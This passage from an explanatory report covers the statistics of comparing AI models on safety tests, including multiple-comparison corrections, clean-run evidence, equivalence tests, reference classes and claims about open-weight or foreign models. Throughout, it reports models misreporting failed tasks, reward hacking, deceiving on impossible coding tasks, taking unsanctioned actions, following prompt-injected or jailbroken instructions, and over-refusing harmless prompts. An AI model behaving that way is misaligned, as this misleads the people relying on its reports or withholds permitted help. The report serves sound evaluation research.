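Variation in question difficulty may cancel less when two models are compared on safety tests. Wang suggests that language models find the same questions hard because they learn from similar data by similar methods. They may not also misbehave in the same scenarios, but developers could check this from their own records. If two models have different weaknesses, pairing does little to narrow the interval, and if one tends to fail where the other succeeds, the paired interval is wider than the unpaired one.

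### Many comparisons at once

The helpdesk writer compared two models on one behaviour, but a system card may cover dozens. If two models were equally safe on 20 independent tests, the chance of finding at least one difference significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A writer who reports the largest of 20 gaps is likely to report noise.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 tests, a gap counts only if its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large between equally safe models, is below 0.25%. The helpdesk gap, with a p-value of about 6%, does not count. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead aims to limit the expected share of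 false findings among the differences declared real.

Stricter corrections for multiple comparisons require more data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard would multiply the required number of questions by about 2.11. Even that figure assumes the analyst fixed the list of comparisons before seeing the results. For intervals on fewer than 100 test items, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák correction, which is nearly identical to Bonferroni.

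The gap between two models is often too small to be statistically significant, even before any correction. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examined 394 claims that one model outranks its immediate neighbour from another provider. The median gap was 0.17 standard errors, and 95% of the gaps were no larger than 0.78, compared with the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

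A strict correction for multiple comparisons makes it harder to show that a new model is better or worse than its predecessor, which helps a developer whose new model has regressed. When a missed regression would do more harm than a false alarm, it makes sense to screen with a lenient method and then rerun the tests that suggest a regression, using new scenarios.

### When the behaviour never occurs

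Even if model B had not misreported in any of 500 runs, its true rate of misreporting could still be above zero. If the true rate were p, the chance of 500 clean runs would be (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. It puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/n after n independent runs without an event.

The limit is much higher if the runs are not independent. If all ten runs within each of 50 scenarios always gave the same result, 500 clean runs would provide only as much evidence as 50 independent runs, and the limit would be about 6%. The five models with no unsanctioned actions in AISI's test had fewer than nine runs each on average. Nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of 28%, which is higher than the 21% measured for Mythos 5.

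Kaur asks how far a clean result should change a tester's mind. Take two hypotheses: the model misbehaves at a worrying rate, p_u, or at a lower, acceptable rate, p_s. Each clean run is slightly more likely under the acceptable rate, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the worrying one by (1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s). To bring those odds down to a fraction τ of their starting value, the tester needs at least this many clean runs:

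n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]

If a model's rate of harmful behaviour is either 1% or 0.5%, it takes 458 clean runs to cut the odds that it is the higher rate to a tenth of their starting value. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, it takes 4,602. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and 520 clean runs would leave the odds of 0.1% over 0.05% at 77% of their starting value. Clean runs are therefore weakest as evidence about rare, severe behaviour, which is what worries people most.

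Kaur acknowledges that the core of this is a classical result that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. The arithmetic is easy to check. The preprint's stronger conclusion, that no benchmark of feasible size can certify the absence of very rare behaviour, depends on assuming that a benchmark can have at most 100,000 prompts and that the prompts are independent.

It also applies to fixed lists of prompts, and a skilled tester can learn more from a single attempt. Kaur gives an example, with made-up rates, of a red-teaming campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. But a tester who sends a hundred prompts, each building on the last reply, has completed only one trial. And if the campaign would succeed equally often against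 both kinds of model, a failed campaign is no evidence either way.

Comparing two models' rates requires more data than setting a limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts per model, roughly ten times the 458 needed for the clean result on a single model.

### No difference found, or shown to be equivalent

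Because such large tests are rare, many safety comparisons find no statistically significant difference. A typical example is OpenAI's remark that most regressions from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5 were not statistically significant. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable", so some of these regressions could still be real.

An evaluator who wants to claim that two models are equally safe has to choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, before seeing the results. The standard procedure is then to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the new model is worse by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is better by more than that. If each test uses a 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin on either side of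 zero.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested for equivalence to find out whether scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work into steps, change the model's results on safety benchmarks. It showed equivalence within a margin of two points in four of 12 comparisons. For one scaffold, ReAct, the overall difference was statistically significant and within the margin, so the effect was probably real but too small to matter by the study's standard.

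A two-point margin is too wide for the helpdesk. Suppose models C and D each misreport in 10 of 500 independent runs. The 90% interval for their difference is −1.5 to 1.5 points, so they pass as equivalent. But the interval is also consistent with one misreporting about twice as often as the other. With a half-point margin, testers would need about 13,400 runs of each model for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence, even if both true rates were exactly 2%. For the original pair, A and B, the test shows neither a difference at the 95% level nor equivalence within two points.

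### Why "twice as risky" is unstable

A ratio of two low rates depends heavily on the few events in the denominator. If B had misreported in 7 runs instead of 10, A's rate would have been 2.9 times B's. If B had misreported in 13, A's rate would have been 1.5 times B's. Between those two cases, the difference in rates would have fallen only from 2.6 percentage points to 1.4.

If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of A's rate to B's is about 0.9 to 4.2. With the design effect of 3.7, it is roughly 0.5 to 8.4, so the data behind "twice as risky" are compatible with A's rate being anywhere from half to eight times B's. The interval widens as the behaviour gets rarer. If one model misreports twice in 500 runs and another once in 500, the first also misreports "twice as often", but a rough interval for that ratio is 0.2 to 22. The difference between the two rates is 0.2 percentage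 points, give or take 0.7.

In AISI's test, the share of affected runs was about seven times as high for Mythos 5 as for Sol. Even if every run had been independent, the interval for that ratio would extend from roughly 1 to 55, because only one Sol run was affected. The ratio has no finite value when the denominator is zero, as with OpenAI's figures of 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. A few dozen independent runs of each model would still be enough to establish a difference that large.

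## How to choose a reference class

Testers can compare two models only if they can run both. But people often need a rate for a model that nobody has tested, or for a behaviour too rare to appear in an affordable test, so the evidence has to come from other models. Choosing those models is the reference class problem that the 787 passenger faced. Philosophers have worked on it for more than 150 years without finding a rule that always gives one answer, but testers can build most of a practical procedure from their attempts.

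### From Venn to Salmon

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn observed that any person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. In one of his examples, 98 in 100 men aged 30 live another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer do. Someone estimating whether a man in all three classes will survive the year has to choose among three different rates.

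When one class lies inside another, Venn preferred the narrower one because its members resemble the case more closely, unless it had too few members to give a stable average. He found the problem harder when classes only partly overlap. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both figures could be true whether the island harmed almost all English consumptives or helped almost all of them. Venn would have trusted the figure for consumptives, since the state of a person's lungs probably matters more than their birthplace. But he noted that this judgement relies on knowledge beyond the two statistics.

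The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Salmon (1971) points out in *Statistical Explanation* that narrowness and reliable statistics conflict, because a narrower class usually has less data. Reichenbach knew this. He held that a probability strictly belongs to a sequence of events, that the probability of a single event is a useful fiction, and that practical needs often determine the choice of class.

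Salmon proposed choosing a reference class by relevance rather than narrowness. A property is statistically relevant if splitting the class by it changes the rate. To estimate a man's chance of surviving ten years, it makes sense to split by age, occupation and health but not by eye colour or licence plate, because an irrelevant split discards data without changing the rate. A class is homogeneous if no property splits it into parts with different rates, and Salmon's rule is to use the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case.

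The rule needs a restriction, because the outcome itself would split almost any class perfectly. In *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes* (1977), Salmon also excludes properties that depend on the outcome indirectly. One of his examples is a newspaper edition published two days before an edition reporting a fatal accident. The earlier edition precedes the accident, but nobody can describe it that way until the report appears. "Models that their developers later withdrew for safety reasons" is a similar class. It probably has a high rate of misbehaviour, but nobody can tell at release whether a new model belongs to it.

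In a reply also called *Statistical Explanation*, Hugh Lehman argued that scientific explanations cannot in general meet the homogeneity requirement. Salmon had already allowed for weaker standards in practice. He called a class epistemically homogeneous if people suspect that it is mixed but don't know which property would split it, and practically homogeneous if they know the property but can't reasonably find out which members have it. Many classes of AI models are homogeneous only in the practical sense, because outsiders know that training data affect behaviour but seldom know what a particular model's data contained.

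Even truly homogeneous reference classes can give different probabilities for the same case. Salmon imagines a sequence of draws from an urn in which red comes up in a quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three-quarters of the even-numbered ones, with no further pattern in either. The second draw belongs to both classes, and because two is the only even prime, no other draw does.

### Alfred at the rodeo

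The same difficulty arises with people, as in a rodeo case that L. Jonathan Cohen introduced in 1977. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, quote a version by Renée Jorgensen Bolinger in which 99% of everyone at the rodeo failed to pay, but only 10% of the former boy scouts and 33% of the Canadians did. The problem is to estimate how likely it is that Alfred, the only Canadian former scout there, failed to pay.

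Reichenbach's rule and Salmon's both exclude the whole crowd, since being a scout and being Canadian each change the rate greatly. But neither rule chooses between the scouts and the Canadians, because neither group contains the other. The group that contains only people like Alfred has one member, Alfred himself, whose behaviour is in question.

The head counts in this version happen to show that Alfred paid. Nine of the ten scouts and two of the three Canadians paid, which makes 11, but only ten of the 1,000 people at the rodeo paid. So someone who paid must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. The rates alone would not be enough to show this.

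### A model in two classes

Suppose a new model has open weights and reasoning training. Testers have found that open-weight models misreport 20% of failed tasks and that reasoning-trained models misreport 5%, but none of the models they tested had both features.

Both invented figures are correct for the models behind them. The new model's rate depends on how the two properties combine, which neither figure describes. One simple possibility is that each property multiplies the rate by a fixed factor. The prediction then depends on a third rate, that of models with neither property:

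| Rate with neither property | Effect of open weights | Effect of reasoning training | Predicted rate with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | × 5 | × 1.25 | 25% |
| 10% | × 2 | × 0.5 | 10% |
| 20% | × 1 | × 0.25 | 5% |
| 40% | × 0.5 | × 0.125 | 2.5% |

The new model's rate could therefore be higher than both class rates, lower than both, or between them. The multiplication is itself an assumption, because reasoning training might reduce misreporting in large models and increase it in small ones. Averaging the two figures to get 12.5% is no better justified. A cautious company might plan for 20%, but that is a judgement about the consequences of being wrong, and 20% would not be cautious in the first row of the table.

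### Other interpretations of probability

This might seem to be a problem only for people who define probability as a long-run frequency. On the logical interpretation, a probability is instead the degree to which evidence supports a statement, and on the subjective interpretation, it is someone's degree of belief. Salmon thought neither interpretation had any special difficulty with single events.

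Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the reference class problem arises under every interpretation of probability that gives useful guidance. A purely subjective theory requires only that a person's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. It would allow a belief of 5%, 20% or 90% that the new model will misreport its next failed task, so it avoids the problem by not recommending any figure. If the theory adds that beliefs should match known frequencies, the problem returns because the person has to decide which frequencies to use. The propensity interpretation, which treats a probability as a tendency of a physical set-up, has its own version of the problem because someone has to specify the set-up.

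Hájek himself holds that every probability is conditional. On his view, the probability of misreporting given open weights can differ from the probability given reasoning training without contradiction, because neither is an estimate of some unconditional probability. But he accepts that this leaves the practical question of which conditional probability to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point against a proposal to treat such probabilities as degrees of belief, arguing that the hard part is working out which objective facts should constrain the belief.

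### Many predictions instead of one

Roth and Tolbert agree that data cannot settle a case like Alfred's. They call this the individual reference class problem and distinguish it from the problem at scale, which arises when someone makes predictions about a whole population. For example, a hospital might use a program to predict which of thousands of patients will need to return. Two such programs could fit the data equally well and still disagree about many patients, leaving the hospital with no good reason to prefer either. Roth and Tolbert argue that the hospital can resolve this problem with enough data.

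They call the programs models, but "predictor" avoids confusion with AI models. A predictor f gives each member of the population a probability, and the outcome F is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The predictor is consistent with a class S, to within a tolerance ε, if its average prediction for the class is close to the class's actual rate:

| average of f over S − average of F over S | ≤ ε

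A predictor is multicalibrated if it is consistent with every class on a chosen list, even when the classes overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2018, showed that a multicalibrated predictor always exists and that a simple method finds one. An analyst starts with any predictor, looks for a class where its average is wrong, shifts its predictions for that class, and repeats. Each shift lowers the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. The process has to end because the score cannot fall below zero.

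Two predictors can pass every check on the list and still disagree. Roth and Tolbert resolve this by making a new class from the cases on which the predictors disagree. Suppose a regulator has a register of 10,000 AI deployments and wants to predict which will have a serious false report in their first month. One predictor gives every open-weight deployment a 20% chance, and another gives every reasoning-trained deployment a 5% chance. Their predictions differ by 15 percentage points for the 1,000 deployments whose models have both properties.

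The two predictions for those 1,000 deployments differ by 15 points, so at least one must be wrong by 7.5 points or more, and a large enough sample of the deployments will show which. If the true rate is 8%, the first predictor was 12 points too high and the second 3 points too low. Correcting the first predictor for this group, which is a tenth of the register, lowers its Brier score by 0.12² × 0.1, or 0.00144. Correcting the second as well removes the disagreement.

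Each predictor will usually be higher than the other in some cases and lower in others. The analyst separates the two kinds of case, so that the differences don't cancel out, and checks the larger group. Repeating this produces two predictors that rarely differ by much, and neither is less accurate than at the start. In Roth and Tolbert's example, the predictors end up within five points of each other on 95% of cases, after about 800 rounds and with about 34,000 data points. These figures leave out constant factors, but they do not grow with the number of properties recorded for each case.

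The method requires outcomes from the disputed cases. The regulator has 1,000 deployments to sample, but testers have no results for models like the new one. If the population consists of AI models instead of deployments, nobody has 34,000 of them. Millions of runs on a few models would not be enough, because the result assumes independent draws from the population of interest.

Agreement between predictors doesn't establish the risk in a single case either. The two may still differ widely on up to 5% of cases, which could include the one being assessed. Where they agree, their prediction may be right only on average. If half of the 1,000 deployments had a 1% chance of a serious false report and the other half a 15% chance, a prediction of 8% would match the group's average but be wrong for every deployment. The analyst would not discover this if nothing in the register distinguished the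 two halves.

### A procedure

Someone who needs a reference class can combine these ideas as follows:

1. State the decision, the behaviour that matters to it, and the rate that would change it.
2. List the properties that could cause the behaviour.
3. Find the narrowest class, defined by those properties, with comparable results from enough models.
4. Before looking at the rates, write down the class, the splits to try, and how large a gap would matter.
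5. Split the class in those ways, and narrow it if a gap is large enough and unlikely to be chance.
6. Report the answer under each reasonable rival class.

The first step sometimes makes the others unnecessary. If the helpdesk company would accept any misreporting rate below 30%, every figure in the table of combined effects leads to the same decision. If its limit is 10%, the decision depends on whether it uses the 5% or the 20% class, and the company would do better to test the model than to argue about classes. In 60 independent failed tasks, it should expect about three misreports if the rate is 5% and 12 if it is 20%. If it accepts the model after six or fewer misreports, it would make the wrong choice about 3% of the time at either rate. The class matters more when the model isn't available for testing, or when the behaviour is too rare to show up in 60 tasks.

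The list of causes in the second step has to be short, because ten yes-or-no properties divide models into 1,024 groups, most of which will be empty. Venn's reason for preferring lungs to birthplace is a good guide to which causes to include. For misreporting, one candidate cause is training that rewards a model when its work merely looks finished.

In the third step, "enough models" means enough different models, not many runs of one model. Two closely related models, such as two versions of the same model, add less information than two unrelated ones.

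Writing the choice down in advance matters because even a small class can be split in many ways. Eight models can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, one of which puts the four highest rates together. An analyst who looks at the rates first can therefore always find a split that seems relevant. If the analyst instead names the property beforehand and predicts which group will have the higher rates, an irrelevant property will separate the groups perfectly as predicted only one time in 70. The chance is one in 20 for six models in groups of three, and at least one in ten for five models. Even a perfect split of five models therefore cannot meet the usual 5% standard, and failing to find a relevant split among them is very weak evidence that the class is homogeneous.

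People also have a motive to choose the class after the rates are known. Venn imagined an insurance office that charged English people in Madeira a high premium and consumptives a low one, and saw that English consumptives would all apply as consumptives. Similarly, the developer of an open-weight reasoning model would probably prefer to describe it as a reasoning model, a class with a rate of 5%, while a competitor would emphasise the open weights.

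Analysts who fix the reference class in advance may overlook a relevant property that they notice only in the results. They should report such a finding, say that they made it after seeing the data, and check it on models other than the ones that suggested it.

A report following the sixth step would give two estimates for the new model, 20% from open-weight models and 5% from reasoning-trained models, and state that no tested model had both properties. The true rate could easily be outside the range from 5% to 20%, so the range is not a confidence interval.

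### Common classes

Several common classes of AI model do badly at the second step because people drew them for purposes other than predicting behaviour. One is open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights does not change how it responds to a given prompt under the same test conditions, though it does let users remove safeguards or retrain the model, which matters a lot for some kinds of misuse. If open-weight models misreport refunds more often, the cause must be something that tends to accompany open release, such as smaller size or less safety training, and that would be the better property to use. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, restating Salmon's idea in terms of predictive variables, says a variable is irrelevant if changing it makes no difference once the others are fixed. For example, taking birth control pills makes no difference to whether a man gets pregnant.

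A developer's country is relevant to procurement and export controls because it determines which government has power over the company. As a predictor of model behaviour, country is mostly a proxy for other factors, including the languages in the training data and the practices of a few large developers. To show that country improves predictions beyond these factors, an analyst would need several developers from each country, with models of similar size and training. Otherwise, a claim about Chinese or American models may only describe one or two companies.

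Legal compute thresholds serve a different purpose. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can apply this test before anyone has evaluated the model, which makes it useful for deciding who has extra duties. But there is little reason to expect a model just below the threshold to behave differently from one just above it, and models above it can differ greatly in behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are presumably both above it, yet in OpenAI's test with a planted shortcut, only Sol mounted substantial attacks. Training compute may still help predict behaviour that requires skill, but for that it makes more sense to use the actual amount than a single cut-off.

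The developer is a more plausible cause, since models from one company often share data, staff and safety training, but these change between releases. Someone using OpenAI's older models as the reference class for Astra would have badly underestimated its rate in AISI's supply-chain simulations. Judging by Sol, they would also have overestimated its rate in the shortcut test.

A model family, meaning models from one generation or with a common base, may be a more homogeneous reference class. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, two members of the GPT-5.6 family, Sol and Luna, had rates within one percentage point of each other both with and without the approval policy. Astra's rate was less than half of theirs in both conditions. This evidence comes from only one set of tests and two members of one family. Families also tend to be small, so even a relevant class may have too little data.

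Training method is probably closest to a cause of behaviour, but the usual labels are too coarse. OpenAI's o3 and gpt-5-thinking both have reasoning training, but o3's deception rate in the impossible coding tasks was nearly three times as high. "Reasoning-trained" covers models rewarded for correct answers, for passing software tests, or for satisfying a model acting as judge, and these rewards could affect honesty differently. Outsiders could split the class by reward only if developers published what they rewarded.

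## When results from several models support a claim about their class

A claim such as "open-weight models misreport more often than closed ones" covers models that nobody has tested, including some that don't exist yet. The sample size for such a claim is the number of models tested, however many runs each gets.

### Eight models, 4,000 runs

Suppose testers give four open-weight and four closed models the helpdesk test, with 500 independent runs of each.

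| Class | Misreporting rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 4%, 10%, 22%, 44% | 20% |
| Closed | 1%, 3%, 8%, 52% | 16% |

One analyst pools the runs and finds that the open models misreported in 400 of 2,000 runs and the closed models in 320 of 2,000. The gap of four percentage points is about 3.3 standard errors. If the true pooled rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 1,000 tests. The analyst concludes that open-weight models misreport more often.

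A second analyst treats each model as one observation. The gap is still four points, but models within each class differ so much that the standard error is about 15 points instead of 1.2. The t-statistic is therefore about 0.3, and with eight models it would need to be about 2.4 to be significant. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −33 to 41 points.

The first analyst has good evidence that these four open models misreport more often, on average, than these four closed ones. The conclusion about open-weight models in general depends on the second calculation, and a single model could reverse it. If the open model at 44% is left out, the open average falls to 12% and the closed models, at 16%, look worse. Leaving out the closed model at 52% instead lowers the closed average to 4%.

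More runs of the same eight models would hardly change this. If models really vary this much, testers would need about 440 models of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of four points.

### Predicting the next model

A company considering a new open-weight model cares more about where that model's rate might fall than about the class average. Statisticians estimate this with a random-effects model, also called a hierarchical model, in which the AI models' true rates vary around a class average and the results of each model's runs vary around its true rate.

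Analysts usually describe the upper layer in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate cannot go below 0% or above 100% but its log-odds can take any value:

log-odds of model i = μ + uᵢ, where uᵢ has mean 0 and standard deviation τ

Here μ is the class average and τ measures heterogeneity. The four open models have average log-odds of −1.72 (a rate of 15%) and a standard deviation of 1.26. Sampling error accounts for less than 2% of the variance between the models, so nearly all of it is heterogeneity.

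If the log-odds follow a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval for one new model, based on k tested models with standard deviation s, is:

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

With four models, t is 3.18, and the interval runs from −6.2 to 2.8, or about 0.2% to 94% when converted back into rates. We can therefore predict almost nothing about a fifth open model from these four. The interval for the class average omits the 1 under the square root, so it is narrower, at roughly 2% to 57%.

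Testing more models narrows the interval for the class average much more than the interval for a new model's rate. With 40 open models and the same average and spread, the interval for the average would shrink to between 11% and 21%, while a new model's rate could still be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. If models in a class differ enough, even a precise class average can be nearly useless for predicting the rate of any one model.

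Hierarchical models are more helpful when a model has only a few results of its own. Suppose a fifth open model has no misreports in 20 runs. Its estimated misreport rate is zero from those runs alone, but roughly 4% when they are combined with the average and spread of the other four models. The estimate for a model with 500 runs would barely change, because its own results would outweigh those of the class. Luettgau and colleagues at AISI built *HiBayES* (2025), a framework for fitting hierarchical models to evaluation results, partly for tests with fewer than 20 data points.

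This assumes that the models are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher rate from one than from another. If the new model is a minor update of the open model at 4%, the older version's rate is better evidence than the class average. If the new model is ten times larger than the others, the analyst can add size as a predictor and assume exchangeability only between models of similar size, but must then also estimate the effect of size from the same four models.

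Exchangeability is hard to defend when testers choose models because they are popular, powerful or already notorious. An interval based on such models may not apply to an obscure one.

### Related models count for less

The calculation for the eight models also treated them as independent, but AI models often share an origin. Many open-weight models are fine-tuned versions of another company's base model, made by training its weights further. If six fine-tuned versions of the open model at 44% were added to the test and behaved like the original, the open average would rise from 20% to 34% with almost no new evidence about open-weight models in general.

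Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, also connects models. DeepSeek, for example, used R1's output to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a trait can pass between models through seemingly unrelated data. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but the effect depended on the two models having the same base.

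Models from different developers may be alike too, because they learn from much of the same text. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture agreed more, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither. These were errors of ability, so the correlation for misbehaviour could be higher or lower.

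The design effect for repeated runs on one scenario also applies to related models. Suppose 12 open-weight models come from three families of four, and the correlation between log-odds within a family is 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, so the 12 models give about as much information about the class average as 3.5 independent ones. Three families are too few to estimate the correlation well, which is a good reason to report the number of families and developers tested as well as the number of models.

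### Gray Swan's tracker

Readers might make this kind of claim about a class of models from a recent set of results. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) announced its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public collection of 17 benchmarks for comparing AI models. One benchmark covers reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the intended task. NIST, the US standards agency, traces the problem to reinforcement learning, where a model can converge on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Another covers indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, such as a web page.

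iAfrica, summarising a report by TechCrunch, wrote that open-weight models were "generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones". It also listed open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot "among the worst" for reward hacking. UA.News, in *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, made clear that two closed models had even higher rates than those open ones. Fakti.bg added a prompt-injection figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

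| Test | Lowest rates reported | Highest rates reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (25 scenarios) | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%; Grok 4.7 50.9% |
| Prompt injection (within 15 attacks) | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%; Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% |

Closed models have both the lowest and highest rates of reward hacking, as in the invented example. A prediction of a closed model's rate based on its class would have to span at least 0.8% to 62.8%, a range that includes every open model. The press reports gave figures only for models near the extremes, so we could learn little about either class from their average.

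Grouping the closed models by developer appears to fit the results better. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, while models from xAI and Google had the two highest rates. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), an earlier study of how often models exploit flaws in a task's specification, found a partly similar order, with the highest rates for xAI's Grok 4 and the lowest for Claude models. Two studies with different tests and model generations are better evidence of a developer effect than one. But seven good results from two developers are closer to two observations than to seven, and they can't predict how a third company's closed model will behave.

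For prompt injection, the class claim has more support because UA.News also reports that open models generally did worse. "Generally" still allows exceptions, and the two models with the lowest rates come from the same company and generation. A model counts as compromised if any of 15 attacks works, so the percentages aren't rates per attack.

Google's models have the highest rate in one row of the table and the lowest in the other. These results come from different models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, but they show why a claim about a class has to name the behaviour. The claim that "open models are less safe" combines a test where open models seem to do worse as a group with one where some closed models do worse than every open model.

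Results differ on other tests of reward hacking. On AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which has 1,000 reasoning tasks, GPT-5 had four reward hacks, while several open-weight Qwen and OLMo models and the closed Gemini 3 Flash preview had none. In the research blog post *reward hacking*, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b stood out for manipulating Python instead of solving puzzles, so neither a model's developer nor its openness consistently predicts reward hacking.

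Capability might explain some of these differences, because a model has to find a loophole before it can exploit it. Rogero argues in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. Yet some of the strongest models have the lowest rates on Gray Swan's test, so capability can't be the only factor. Evaluators would need to match open and closed models on capability, and ideally on release date, before attributing a gap between them to anything else.

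The published figures differ slightly. Gray Swan names five models with the lowest hack rates, from 0.7% to 9.5%, including GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.2 Astra. Press reports give the lowest rate as 0.8% and attribute it to GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures might come from different versions of the results. This doesn't affect the comparison between classes, but someone choosing between the top models should check which version each figure comes from.

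The number of scenarios also matters for that choice. With only 25 equally weighted scenarios, the 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 could come from a single scenario, if the two models behaved identically in the other 24 and differed by about 83 points in that one.

### Who tests, and under what conditions

Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells evaluations to AI developers. Its sales page *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers adversarial tests that compare a developer's model with its peers, and the company says in *Research-First AI Security* that the world's leading AI labs use its services. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists Gray Swan among the outside organisations that tested models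 before release.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which did best on reward hacking, are among the companies that have used Gray Swan's tests. *Gray Swan*, a set of notes on the company, describes prompt-injection tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and says that Gray Swan and Anthropic together corrected grading problems in one benchmark. NVIDIA, also a partner, helped develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks, though not the two in the table, and on the same day launched its own suite of risk tests for AI models, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

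These ties don't show that anyone altered the results, and NVIDIA's Nemotron had the worst reported score on prompt injection despite the partnership. A more plausible concern is that a developer that has paid a testing company for attacks may train its next model to resist them. That model could then do better on the company's public benchmark than against attackers who use other methods. An independent team could check this by attacking the same models with methods that Gray Swan did not develop.

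The way models are accessed for testing can also favour one class. People can download an open-weight model and run it without any extra protection, while closed models usually come through a developer's service, which may filter requests or monitor use. A gap in results between the two classes may therefore come from this protection rather than better training. The gap can still matter to a company choosing which model to deploy. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that a company hosting an open model itself wants to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in".

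### From DeepSeek to "foreign AI"

Claims about models from a particular country have the same structure, but the models usually come from fewer independent developers. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their tasks.

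The 86-point gap on jailbreaking is far too large to be due to sampling error, and it is useful to anyone deciding whether to use R1-0528. But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the evaluation demonstrated why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", which is a claim about every other country's models based on evidence from one company's models.

DeepSeek's three models provide fewer than three independent observations because R1 and R1-0528 were both built on the base model of DeepSeek-V3, and V3.1 was built on an extended version of the same base. Three of the four American models were OpenAI's (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss), and the fourth was Anthropic's Opus 4. The comparison therefore covered one Chinese model family and models from two American developers.

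The choice of American models may have increased the gap. In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues tested models with 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and gave each model an average risk score out of 100. DeepSeek-R1 scored 78, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66, OpenAI's o1 22 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14. DeepSeek-R1's score was 5.5 times Claude's but only 1.2 times Gemini's, so an evaluation that used Gemini as its American reference would have reached a much milder conclusion. The closed American models' scores differed by up to 52 points, while DeepSeek-R1's was 12 points above the highest of them.

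The low scores also came with unnecessary refusals, which Knight and colleagues measured by giving each prompt a harmless counterpart. Claude had the highest over-refusal score of the models they highlighted, at 21.8 out of 100, while Gemini's was 1.4 and DeepSeek's 0.06. Part of the difference in risk could therefore reflect how willing each developer was to let its model refuse.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights on its own servers, while GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only through their developers' services. Including gpt-oss, an open-weight American model, was good design because it can help separate the effect of country from the effect of openness, though one such model is not enough to do this reliably.

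### Chinese agents in the Reuters review

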